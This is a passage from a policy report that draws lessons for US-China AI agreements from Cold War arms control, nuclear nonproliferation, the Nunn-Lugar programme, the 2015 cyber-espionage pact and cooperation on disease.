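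Some restraint may have briefly outlasted New START. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Neither government published such a deal. On the day the treaty expired, the two governments agreed to restore a high-level military dialogue suspended since 2021. But when the six months ended in August, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that no arms control dialogue was under way and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals.

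On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war must never be fought. Reagan and Gorbachev had said the same in 1985, and Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits that statement with preparing the way for the treaties of 1987 and 1991. In the Shenzhen declaration, the three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

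### Did restraint cost either side anything?

Sceptics can point to many promises that required little sacrifice. In October 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union supported a United Nations General Assembly call for all countries to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, but the United States had no plans to put any there. That same year, the United States suggested that the two countries destroy 30 medium bombers a month, when the aircraft were already becoming obsolete. The 1964 cuts in fissile material production covered material that Johnson did not need.

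| Restraint | Did it cost either side something it wanted? | Could the other side see a breach? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt to all tests, 1958 | Yes, both militaries wanted to test | In the atmosphere, yes; underground, often not | Ended after almost three years |
| No tests above ground, 1963 | Some, though both could test underground | Yes | Both still observe it |
| Less fissile material, 1964 | Very little | Large plants, yes; output, no | Soviet compliance doubtful |
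| Limits on missile defence, 1972 | Yes, more so as the technology improved | Yes | United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Limits on deployed warheads, 1991 and 2010 | Yes | Yes, with inspectors | Last treaty expired in 2026 |

The objection explains some of this record. Governments quickly made promises that barely restricted their militaries, and often left themselves a way around the more restrictive ones. But the objection also implies that the least restrictive promises will be the most reliably kept, and the 1964 cuts do not fit. The Soviet Union may have broken even that modest promise, because no one could see whether it had kept it. The ban on atmospheric tests was more restrictive. The Joint Chiefs said in April 1963 that only a vigorous programme "in all environments" would preserve American superiority, and the ban held anyway. How much a promise restricted their militaries affected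 whether the superpowers would make it, but whether they kept it depended more on whether others could see them break it.

Fear of war could therefore partly replace a common enemy. In repeated-game terms, the Cuban missile crisis lowered the payoff both governments expected from mutual defection, and they soon agreed on the hotline and the test ban. But fear alone was not enough to produce agreement. Both superpowers also feared war during the Berlin crisis of 1961, yet they resumed nuclear testing that year. The United States and Russia later let New START expire at a time when the United Nations secretary-general called the nuclear risk the highest in decades.

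By then Washington had come to see nuclear competition as a contest among three powers. Any limit it accepted with Russia would also restrict the forces it could use to deter China, which has about 600 warheads and refuses to negotiate while it has so few. The Soviet Union similarly rejected a freeze in 1964 because it would have preserved American superiority. It signed the first limits on missiles in 1972, once it had caught up. A government that believes it is behind in AI has the same reason to refuse a cap, however much it fears an accident or a war.

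## American and Soviet cooperation against the spread of nuclear weapons

Rivals can agree more easily to keep nuclear weapons from other countries than to limit their own arsenals, because stopping the spread protects an advantage that both already have. By the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union shared this interest. The danger came from outside both of them, but it came from many countries, several of them allies of one superpower or the other.

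### China's bomb

China was the most likely common enemy. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reports that in January 1963 Kennedy told his National Security Council that the main purpose of a test ban treaty was to halt or delay a Chinese bomb. The next day Harriman suggested a trade to him. The Soviet government dreaded a nuclear-armed Germany, so the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to keep the bomb from both Germany and China. Together they could "compel China to stop nuclear development", if necessary by threatening to destroy its facilities.

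That April the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the Defense Secretary a list of ways to make China accept a test ban, from diplomatic campaigns to a nuclear strike on a single target. They expected an American attack to bring retaliation, but thought Soviet cooperation might make China give in quickly.

Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, raised the subject over lunch with Dobrynin in May. Dobrynin complained instead about the Multilateral Force, a planned NATO fleet of nuclear missiles that would give West Germany a part in nuclear decisions. Kennedy considered giving up the fleet, but his Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, objected that the allies were too deeply involved.

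In July, Kennedy told Harriman to find out in Moscow whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme himself or accept American action. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that when he asked about China, Khrushchev looked around the table, asked where China was and suggested that Harriman go to Peking if he could get a visa. Khrushchev later said that a nuclear China would become more restrained, because those without such weapons "shouted the loudest". According to an American memorandum in the National Security Archive, he also argued that exploding a bomb was a long way from producing nuclear weapons.

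Khrushchev may have preferred to isolate China through the test ban. A Soviet newspaper editor predicted that if all other countries signed it, developing countries would put great pressure on China, according to Harriman's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union to the Department of State*. Burr and Richelson write that the quarrel with Beijing already dismayed some Soviet leaders, and that Khrushchev could hardly have discussed action against another socialist state. Bundy met Dobrynin again in September 1964, but the Soviet government remained unwilling, and China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

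Five years later, during the border clashes of 1969, the roles were reversed. A Soviet diplomat in Washington asked how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites, but Nixon would not support one. Both superpowers had considered destroying China's weapons programme, but at different times.

### The bargain of 1968

The two governments compromised over West Germany's access to nuclear weapons. President Johnson let the Multilateral Force lapse, and by the end of 1966 American and Soviet negotiators had largely agreed on a rule that no nuclear power could transfer its weapons "to any recipient whatsoever". In return, the Soviet Union dropped its demand that the treaty ban American bombs kept under American guard in allied countries. The two governments presented identical drafts in August 1967, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968.

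The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the five countries that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their arsenals. Every other member promises not to make or acquire one and accepts inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, those members keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

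The superpowers had earlier competed to supply nuclear technology. *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (Watson Institute, 2019) recounts that in the 1950s both gave up secrecy and shared the technology with allies such as France and China, and only later worked together to found the IAEA and place safeguards on nuclear assistance. Wasil and colleagues explain that the agency cannot punish violators itself but reports violations to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions. Either superpower could therefore protect a violator with its veto.

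### The suppliers and the Kalahari

In May 1974 India, which had not signed the treaty, tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The following year seven exporting countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began to meet in London. In 1978 a larger group published guidelines listing equipment and materials that members would export only under safeguards. The members also promised restraint in selling plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium.

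The suppliers' main disputes over exports divided the United States from its allies more than from the Soviet Union. West Germany had agreed in 1975 to sell Brazil the equipment for a complete nuclear fuel cycle, and France was planning to sell plutonium plants to Pakistan and South Korea. The Soviet Union favoured requiring buyers to put all their nuclear facilities under safeguards, while France and West Germany resisted.

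In early August 1977, Brezhnev wrote to President Carter that the Soviet Union had detected a nuclear test site in South Africa, and asked for "energetic efforts" to stop a new nuclear state from emerging, according to the National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa's Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023). He also wrote to the British prime minister, James Callaghan. History News Network's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR* reports that a Soviet satellite had found the site in the Kalahari Desert, where South Africa had drilled two shafts 750 feet deep.

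According to the same account, the Americans appear to have had similar pictures already. But on 10 August, Christopher drafted a reply for Carter asking Moscow for the site's coordinates, size and exact nature (*Response to Soviet Message on South Africa*, 1977). American analysts may have had the pictures without recognising what they showed.

Four days later, the U.S. State Department (1977) told the French foreign minister that American intelligence had confirmed a facility with many features of an underground test site. It appealed to France as the other main supplier of South Africa's nuclear industry. Carter told Brezhnev on 15 August that the Soviet report was right, and American officials saw the exchange as one sign of better relations, according to Papers Past's *S.A. action eases East-West strain*. At a press conference the next week, Carter called on South Africa to accept international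 safeguards, the South African Embassy (1977) reported to its government.

Brezhnev risked little by sending the warning. South Africa's white minority government was hostile to the Soviet Union and embarrassing to the West, so he could slow the spread of the bomb and also put Washington in an awkward position. But he also gave the United States, a rival, useful intelligence that it could check and act on within a week. South Africa denied everything and did not carry out the test. It went on to build six bombs, then dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991, so the joint pressure probably prevented a test but did not stop the programme.

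### Was it collusion?

*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2015), argues that the regime worked because the superpowers colluded. In this account, the two powers acted as a cartel and forced some states to comply. This was feasible only because most states complied willingly in return for what the treaty offered them. The superpowers wanted to stop the spread because the first countries to get the bomb after them had disrupted both alliances. France, with its own weapons, left NATO's military command in 1966, and China broke with the Soviet Union.

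A superpower that restrained its allies while its rival armed others would have been worse off than if neither had done anything. In *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, Verdier treats proliferation as many prisoner's dilemmas between neighbouring rivals, which the superpowers could influence with threats and bribes.

Suppose two neighbours, one allied to each superpower, must decide whether to build a bomb. Each gets a payoff of 5 if only it has one, 3 if neither does, 1 if both do and 0 if only its neighbour does. Without outside pressure, both build and get 1. If the United States imposes a penalty of 3 on its ally for building, that ally abstains whatever its neighbour does, but the Soviet ally still builds, so the American ally gets 0 and the Soviet ally gets 5. If both superpowers impose the penalty, both neighbours abstain and get 3. Each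 loses the option of arming but is assured that its neighbour won't arm either.

Coe and Vaynman support their theory with the history of the treaty's negotiation and enforcement, and with a data set on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. Their theory also implies that the treaty system substantially reduced proliferation, which earlier researchers had doubted. Evidence outside their data also supports the theory. The United States made South Korea give up the French plutonium plant, and the Soviet Union generally required its clients to return used reactor fuel, from which they could have extracted plutonium. But each superpower might have restrained its allies just to keep control of them, so these cases are weaker evidence of collusion than the deal over the Multilateral Force, in which one superpower held back because the other did.

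The historian Leopoldo Nuti thinks Coe and Vaynman give too much weight to France and China. In Maddux's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), he emphasises Soviet concern about West Germany and the approach of nuclear parity, which pushed both superpowers to stabilise Europe. This fits what Dobrynin complained about at lunch. It also makes the treaty look less like a joint campaign against outsiders, because the Soviet Union most wanted to limit West Germany, an American ally.

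Other scholars explain restraint by security guarantees. West Germany and Japan had less need for a bomb of their own because the United States promised to defend them. A superpower can make such a promise without its rival's help. The historian Francis Gavin, whose work the same forum discusses, counts these guarantees among the tools Washington used to inhibit proliferation. But Britain and France built bombs despite American protection, and another reviewer, Hal Brands, asks how much of the effect on front-line states such as West Germany came from the promise and how much from the American troops stationed there.

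A third explanation is that the treaty established a norm, and many governments came to see the bomb as something a respectable state doesn't have. Guarantees explain little about Sweden, a neutral country that considered building a bomb and gave up the idea in the 1960s. Cost and American persuasion influenced that decision, and the norm may have too. The end of the Cold War is a better test, because countries should have begun to leave the treaty after the Soviet Union collapsed if superpower pressure alone had kept them in. Instead, members agreed in 1995 to extend it indefinitely. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal, and no other country has tested its first bomb since North Korea did in 2006.

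Of more than 30 countries that have explored nuclear weapons, nine have them today. Collusion between the superpowers probably mattered most in the 1960s and 1970s, when governments were deciding whether to build nuclear weapons and could not yet count on their neighbours not to. It was never dependable when a superpower needed help from a country that was pursuing them. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States wanted Pakistan's help, and Carter's Defense Secretary, Harold Brown, said that Washington still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being".

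### Paying to secure a rival's weapons

In late 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing, Congress let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million to help secure and destroy the nuclear weapons of a country the United States had spent four decades preparing to fight. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar sponsored the law.

By 2013, the American government had counted about 7,600 strategic warheads deactivated, some 900 intercontinental missiles and 155 bombers destroyed, and 33 missile submarines dismantled. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had given up the last of their inherited weapons by the end of 1996. These totals overstate the programme's effect on disarmament because START I already required many of the cuts, though American money made them faster and easier to verify.

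The programme's effect on the danger of theft is harder to measure. Matthew Bunn writes in Bidgood and Potter's *End of an Era* (2021) that security at nuclear sites improved dramatically between 1991 and 2014, but he had helped to shape American policy on it. Smuggling cases give his claim some independent support, although police records omit thieves who were never caught. In December 1994, Czech police seized 2.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in Prague, and no publicly known seizure of such material since then has come close to that amount.

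Russia ended the cooperation in stages. In October 2012 it announced that it would not renew the agreement on its existing terms, and a narrower agreement the next June left out dismantling missiles. By then Russia could pay for much of the work itself, and its officials disliked having Americans at sensitive sites. After Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, Washington cut back contacts and Congress barred most further spending. That December, Russian officials told the Americans that, apart from a few projects, Russia would accept no more help securing nuclear material on its territory from 2015. The danger of theft had shrunk, partly because the programme had worked, but it had not disappeared.

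Joint work outside Russia held up better. In July 2015, sixteen months after Russia annexed Crimea, it joined the United States, China and other powers in an agreement with Iran to limit Iran's nuclear programme. The agreement did not require Russia to open its weapons sites. The United States, not Russia, left the agreement in 2018.

Russia weakened the joint effort to restrain North Korea. It had voted for every round of United Nations sanctions on the country's weapons programmes from 2006 to 2017, but by early 2024 it was firing North Korean shells and missiles in Ukraine. On 28 March 2024, it vetoed the renewal of the UN panel of experts that monitored the sanctions. Thirteen Security Council members voted to keep the panel, and China abstained. The panel closed at the end of April, but the sanctions stayed in force. Russia had found a use for a country it was supposed to help restrain,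 as Washington had with Pakistan, though Russia acted more openly.

The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that competition among the United States, China and Russia is eroding the whole system. Bidgood and Potter add that when officials stop meeting, they lose the personal relationships that earlier negotiations depended on, and each side understands less of what the other fears.

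### Keeping dangerous AI from other hands

The United States and China have a similar interest in keeping the most dangerous AI capabilities from terrorists and criminals, and American officials have already suggested this as a common concern. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a poor model. It relied on inspections, the threat of lost trade and the offer of reactors, which worked on governments but would not work on a terrorist cell. The Nunn-Lugar programme is a closer parallel, because it kept dangerous material from thieves by guarding it at the source.

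For AI, the source is the company that trains a model. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. The United States and China can each afford to guard their own companies' weights, so neither would depend on the other's money the way Russia depended on American money. They may still disagree about how secure the weights should be. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a situation in which rivals deter each other from racing ahead by threatening sabotage. For that to work, laboratories must be secure enough to keep out non-state groups but open enough for rival governments to see and disrupt each other's progress. A government that relies on spying would therefore have mixed feelings about helping its rival's laboratories improve their security.

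A bigger difference is that model weights can be copied. IAEA inspectors check nuclear material against records, and they treat eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. If that much disappears from a store of separated plutonium, they aim to detect the loss within a month. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing. He can also make more copies at almost no cost, and nobody can be sure of recovering them all.

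Many developers also publish their models' weights. The Chinese company DeepSeek released those of its R1 model in January 2025 under a licence that lets anyone copy and modify them, and Alibaba has done the same with many of its models. American companies release some too, as OpenAI did in August 2025, but keep most of their strongest models closed. Users can retrain an open model to remove its safeguards, and the developer has no way to cut them off. Barnett and Scher, who work at an institute that favours halting frontier AI development, expect the open release of highly capable models to drastically increase the danger from malicious actors, for example by helping them develop biological weapons. Open release also benefits outside researchers, who can examine the models, and poorer countries, which can use them without depending on a foreign company.

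The history of nuclear technology suggests that countries competing to share a technology can later work together to control it, as the United States and the Soviet Union did after the 1950s. The reactors they had exported stayed in place, and inspectors could visit them later. An AI agreement, by contrast, could cover only unreleased models. The US and Chinese governments might, for instance, agree on tests for dangerous capabilities and have their companies keep private the weights of any model that failed, much as the nuclear suppliers agreed on a list of sensitive exports.

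China would give up more than the United States under such a rule. Chinese companies release their models openly to win foreign users from American competitors, whereas most leading American companies sell access to closed models and might gain customers if the open ones disappeared. The Chinese government could reasonably suspect a commercial motive behind an American proposal, and it would probably want something in return, as the Soviet Union did over Germany.

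## The 2015 US-China agreement on commercial cyber-espionage

On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced at the White House that neither of their governments would hack companies to help its own businesses. No third state pushed them into the agreement, and they hardly shared a danger, because the United States saw itself as the victim of Chinese theft. China agreed mainly because Obama was threatening sanctions. The agreement therefore shows how far a threat of punishment can substitute for a common enemy, between the same two countries and in a field where, as with AI, the relevant conduct is hard to observe.

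### What the presidents promised

The US and Chinese governments agreed that neither would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property". This included trade secrets and similar business information, but only if the theft was committed "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to companies or industries. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015) uses this wording, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the same commitment in its own list of results. Neither text mentions inspectors or penalties.

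The agreement covered only theft intended to give companies a competitive advantage, so it left ordinary spying alone. Stealing the design of a jet engine for a Chinese airliner would break the promise, but stealing it for the Chinese air force would not. The agreement also did not prohibit thefts like the recent one from the US government's personnel office, in which hackers whom American officials linked to China took records on more than 21 million people. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said in June 2015 that American spies would have done the same if they had the chance.

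The word "knowingly" left another gap. According to the White House transcript, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama told reporters that Xi had said he could not guarantee the behaviour of all 1.3 billion people in China. Obama said he completely understood, and asked only that China not sponsor such theft and that it help enforce the law against those who committed it.

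The two governments also set up a way to handle complaints. Each would answer the other's requests for information about malicious cyber activity, cooperate with investigations and report on the results. Ministers would meet by the end of 2015 and then twice a year to review how promptly and how well each side had responded. If a request led to a dispute, officials could escalate it through a new hotline.

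Both countries promised not to steal secrets for their companies, though each said it did not do so anyway. Two days before the announcement, Xi denied that his government engaged in such theft in any form, according to *U.S. - China Cyber Agreement* by the American security company CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike still thought the agreement significant because China had for the first time recognised a difference between spying for the state and spying for industry. Many Chinese officials had seen that distinction as self-serving, especially after documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the US National Security Agency had broken into the networks of the Chinese company Huawei. In practice, China was to give up valuable commercial espionage, and the United States was to hold back its sanctions.

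### The pressure before the promise

American officials had complained about Chinese hacking for years, with little effect. In February 2013 the security company Mandiant traced years of theft from companies to Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which gave Washington public evidence it could cite. Edward Snowden's leaks that summer turned attention to American spying.

On 19 May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five PLA officers for commercial hacking. It was the first time the United States had brought such charges against foreign government personnel, according to FireEye's 2016 study *Redline Drawn*. China refused to hand over the officers and suspended a joint working group on cyber issues. The indictment embarrassed Beijing but did not penalize the companies that benefited from the stolen secrets.

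Sanctions could target those companies. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that let the government freeze the property of people and firms involved in serious cyberattacks, including the theft of trade secrets. By the end of August, when Xi's state visit was less than a month away, newspapers were reporting that the administration had begun preparing sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals. On 16 September Obama told business leaders that he was preparing measures to show the Chinese "that this is not just a matter of us being mildly upset".

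By then a senior Chinese security official, Meng Jianzhu, had come to Washington for talks. *Chinese cyberattacks on U.S. companies continue, despite cyberagreement* (Dilanian, 2015) attributes the hurried negotiations to the threat of sanctions. CrowdStrike likewise thought that the danger to Chinese economic interests had changed Xi's calculation. At the news conference, Obama said the question was now whether words would be "followed by actions", and that the United States might still punish hackers for what they did before or after the agreement.

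### Did the hacking fall?

FireEye published the best evidence in June 2016. It reviewed the activity of 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests, and found 262 compromises since early 2013 in which a group got into a victim's network from outside. Of these, 182 were in American networks and 80 were in networks in 25 other countries.

The number of Chinese intrusions began to fall in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) gives more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016. The number dipped further just before Xi's visit, and FireEye thought Beijing might have arranged that dip to avoid embarrassment. FireEye concluded that the agreement was part of a change already under way.

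These figures come from FireEye's own customers and investigations, so they miss companies that used another supplier or never discovered a break-in. The monthly chart shows active compromises, so an intrusion that lasted six months probably appears in it six times. If so, part of the fall could reflect companies removing intruders sooner. The counts for the last months are also likely to be too low. Mandiant found that in 2015 an intruder typically went unnoticed for 146 days, so in June 2016 many of that spring's break-ins would still have been undiscovered. But late discovery can't explain a decline that began two years earlier.

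A harder problem is that the agreement forbade only theft for commercial advantage, whereas FireEye counted break-ins for any purpose. Its analysts often saw groups take data, such as navigation technology, that could have served either an army or a company. They also doubted that the Chinese government directed all 72 groups, which ranged from military units to contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals. Laura Galante, FireEye's head of threat intelligence, made both points to Fortune's *Data Sheet* (2016), but added that her company was no longer seeing data theft on the old scale. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that American security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping to the agreement.

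FireEye saw 13 groups continue to break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. It described ten cases, whose targets included semiconductor makers, an aerospace company and a healthcare organisation. In two cases the intruders were gathering files, apparently to steal them, but FireEye did not report seeing business files leave the network after the agreement in any of the ten.

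CrowdStrike had accused China much earlier of breaking the agreement. On 19 October 2015 it announced that hackers linked to the Chinese government had attacked five technology companies and two pharmaceutical companies, beginning on 26 September, the day after the presidents spoke (Menn, 2015, *China tried to hack U.S. firms even after cyber pact*). Its timeline showed 11 attempts in about three weeks, according to Fortune (2015). CrowdStrike's software had blocked them all.

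The hackers got nothing, so nobody could see what they would have taken or who would have received it. CrowdStrike inferred the purpose from the victims, whose secrets seemed more useful to a competitor than to a spy. *CloudStrike's Own Announcement Makes It Clear It Doesn't Have Proof* (emptywheel, 2015) objected that this did not prove commercial theft. Dilanian noted that CrowdStrike had not explained in detail how it traced the attacks to China, although American intelligence officials had often relied on its work. Three weeks was also a short time for an order from Xi to reach every unit and contractor.

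CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, so it had a commercial reason to stress them. FireEye had the same reason but reported a steep decline, which makes its finding more believable. Both accounts could be true, since Chinese groups could have kept trying to break into companies while succeeding much less often than in 2014.

### From renewal to accusation

President Trump's administration at first kept the agreement. In October 2017, at a new dialogue on law enforcement and cybersecurity, American and Chinese officials said they would keep carrying out what Obama and Xi had agreed. The new administration thus renewed a promise it had not made, though neither side had to give up anything at the time to do so.

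Evidence that China was complying was already weakening in 2017. In November, American prosecutors charged three employees of a Chinese security firm with hacking several companies. They had allegedly stolen trade secrets from one of these, the American navigation equipment maker Trimble, in January 2016, four months after the agreement. The indictment did not accuse the Chinese government of directing them, so the charges, even if true, did not establish a breach. CrowdStrike also reported in *An End to "Smash-and-Grab" and a Move to More Targeted Approaches* that Chinese-linked groups became more active during 2017.

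In March 2018 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) finished an investigation into how China obtained American technology. One of its four main findings was that China had conducted and supported intrusions into American companies' networks to steal their secrets. The other three concerned pressure on foreign companies to hand over technology, unfair licensing rules and state-backed purchases of American firms. The tariffs that followed in July were a response to all four. In an update that November, USTR said that Chinese cyber theft had grown more frequent and more sophisticated since March, according to FreightWaves' *USTR*. USTR was defending its own tariffs, but Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, also said that month that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement.

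The most direct official accusation that China had broken the agreement came on 20 December 2018. Prosecutors accused two Chinese men, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, of belonging to a hacking group known as APT10 and working with the Tianjin bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. The Justice Department's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged* describes more than a decade of intrusions that continued into 2018. Rod Rosenstein, the deputy attorney general, said this activity violated the 2015 commitment (*Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*). The secretaries of state and homeland security also accused China of reneging (Fox Business, *US charges 2 hackers with alleged Chinese intelligence ties*). Britain, to which China had made a similar promise in 2015, joined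 in the accusations, SecurityWeek reported.

China denied the charges, and no court has tested them because the two men have never stood trial. The charges that American prosecutors had brought two months earlier against Chinese intelligence officers are weaker evidence of a breach, because the hacking they described ended in May 2015, before the agreement. *US Charges Two Hackers Linked to Chinese Intelligence*, a news report on the December case, mentions those earlier charges as part of the same campaign of prosecutions.

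According to the indictment, APT10 was stealing from companies throughout 2015 and 2016, when commercial hacking is usually said to have fallen. If so, part of its apparent later return may have been the discovery of theft that had never stopped.

### Why it fell, and why it came back

The threat of punishment fits the timing of the decline quite well. The decline began within weeks of the May 2014 indictments and sharpened as Obama prepared sanctions. The Washington Post reported in October 2015 that Chinese police had arrested several hackers at American request shortly before Xi's visit. Beijing probably would not have made those arrests, or sent Meng to Washington, if it had not taken the threat seriously.

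But Xi had his own reasons to rein in the hackers. He took charge of a new central group on internet security in February 2014, before the indictments, and his anti-corruption campaign partly targeted officers who used state resources for private gain. Soldiers who sold stolen designs to companies on the side were a problem for Xi as well as for Obama. At the end of 2015 he put the army's cyber units under a new Strategic Support Force. This reorganisation would have reduced freelance theft with or without an agreement, though it came too late to have started the decline.

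The indictments suggest that the Ministry of State Security took over commercial hacking from the army. The officers indicted in 2014 belonged to the army, while the men charged in 2018 allegedly worked with the ministry. One reading is that the army turned to military targets and left commercial secrets to the ministry, which was better at hiding. The indictments alone cannot establish this, since prosecutors can charge only the people they identify.

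Hacking can become less noticeable without becoming less harmful, as APT10's method shows. From about 2014, the group broke into managed service providers, companies that run computer systems for other businesses, and used the providers' access to reach their clients. One intrusion could give the group access to dozens of firms. In 2016 FireEye described the threat as smaller in volume but more focused, and still successful. A change of technique therefore probably explains some of the fall in FireEye's count, but nobody has measured how much.

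The trade war cannot have started the return of Chinese commercial hacking, because CrowdStrike saw activity rise in 2017 and the first tariffs took effect in July 2018. But it probably removed a reason for China to stop. In 2015 China could avoid sanctions by ending the hacking. The 2018 tariffs were a response to hacking, licensing rules and investment policy together, so ending the hacking alone would not have lifted them. In a May 2024 review, USTR repeated its finding on intrusions and said the tariffs had encouraged China to take steps on only some of the practices it had complained about.

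Meanwhile, the original threat of sanctions had weakened. Obama never imposed the sanctions he had prepared, which was reasonable while the hacking was declining. Trump's administration did not impose them either when it announced indictments in December 2018, three weeks after he and Xi had agreed to a truce in the trade war. Chinese leaders could conclude that Washington would forgo punishing hacking to get other things it wanted.

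The repeated game described earlier, in which cheating was worth 5 a round and mutual restraint 3, illustrates how this affects a bargain. Suppose sanctions would reduce China's payoff by 4, and its leaders put the chance of them at one in two. The expected loss is 2, which lowers the value of cheating to 3 and removes the temptation. If the sanctions stay the same but the leaders come to think the chance is one in four, cheating is worth 4. Restraint then depends on patience again, and δ must be at least 0.33 if the response takes one round and 0.76 if it takes four.

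The threat and Xi's reforms probably each caused part of the fall, and better concealment probably made it look larger than it was. The promise itself seems to have added little to the pressure behind it, apart from giving both governments an agreed line and later giving American officials a specific commitment to accuse China of breaking.

### What carries over to AI

Technical detection was fast in this case, but the official response was slow. CrowdStrike's software caught an intrusion the day after the agreement. Prosecutors took 22 months to charge anyone over the theft from Trimble, and more than four years to charge members of APT10 after the attacks on service providers began. The delay in official response counts as the detection lag, because a cheater has nothing to fear until the other government is sure enough to act. AI-enabled attacks may lengthen this lag, because investigators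 will also have to work out whether a person ordered them.

CrowdStrike could detect intrusions quickly because its software was running on the victims' computers. A company that secretly trained a forbidden AI system would not need to break into anyone's network, so no foreign victim would have logs to examine. The evidence would stay in the company's own data centre, in a country whose government may not want to look. Violations of an agreement limiting AI development would therefore be harder to detect than violations of the 2015 agreement, unless the AI agreement included some form of inspection.

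The line between permitted and forbidden acts would be just as hard to draw. A developer that tests whether its system can break into a power grid may be trying to make it safe or to build a weapon, and much of the work is the same. Theft of AI models would be even harder to classify. Chinese hackers who copied the weights of an American system would break the 2015 promise if they meant to help a Chinese company compete, but not if they meant to help the army, and the same file could serve both purposes. CrowdStrike's *2026 Technology Threat Landscape Report* (2026) found that Chinese-linked groups attacked the technology industry more than any other, and tied this to Beijing's ambitions in AI. These groups accounted for more than 58 per cent of the targeted intrusions in that sector that CrowdStrike attributed to states. Like CrowdStrike's October 2015 report, this one infers motive largely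 from the choice of victims.

A ban on taking model weights for any purpose would be easier to check, because investigators would only have to show who took them. But both governments would have to give up a kind of spying that they allowed themselves in 2015, and tell their intelligence services to stop watching the technology each most fears in the other's hands.

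## US-China cooperation on disease and climate

Unlike commercial hacking, which hurt American companies and helped Chinese ones, a pandemic or a warmer climate harms both countries. Deterrence and concessions, which might work on a hostile state, don't work on a virus. If a shared danger were enough to make rivals cooperate, it should have been enough in these two cases. The two governments built a working partnership on disease after 2003 and reached a series of climate agreements starting in 2014, but by late November 2026 little official cooperation was left on either.

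### What SARS produced

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a new coronavirus disease, appeared in the southern province of Guangdong in late 2002. Local officials hid it from Beijing and the rest of the world. According to *The Key Role of Multilateral Coordination in the U.S.-China Health Relationship*, by the political scientist Deborah Seligsohn, an unofficial source told the World Health Organization (WHO) about rumours of the outbreak on 10 February 2003. In late March, a WHO team of four, two of them from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), arrived in Beijing. The team did not get permission to visit Guangdong until 3 April, the day after the WHO issued its toughest travel warning.

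Beijing announced its own epidemic on 20 April and began to welcome help. About 40 CDC staff then worked in the WHO's Beijing office, entering China on United Nations papers instead of American official passports. Chinese policy changed partly because of fear of the disease and partly because the WHO's travel warnings threatened China's economy. The WHO issued these warnings for many countries, so Chinese leaders could not complain that China had been singled out.

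The partnership grew quickly after that. Under a 2004 influenza agreement, the CDC helped China expand its network for spotting new strains, and the number of Chinese laboratories that could run modern genetic tests rose from about 31 to almost 400. American epidemiologists in Beijing trained Chinese outbreak investigators. For decades, China sent flu samples to the CDC in Atlanta, which used them to help choose each year's vaccine. When Ebola spread through West Africa in 2014, American and Chinese teams worked together in Sierra Leone, and the two governments later helped set up a disease control agency for all of Africa.

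Suspicion was already growing by then. Some American officials told Seligsohn they feared China wanted African samples for surveillance or for its biotechnology companies, but she found no public evidence of either.

### The cuts before 2020

A 2005 agreement on emerging diseases, which had supported much of this work, lapsed in 2017. In 2018, China failed to share samples of a dangerous bird flu despite repeated American requests. That year it also introduced rules that required foreign researchers to get their data through government centres.

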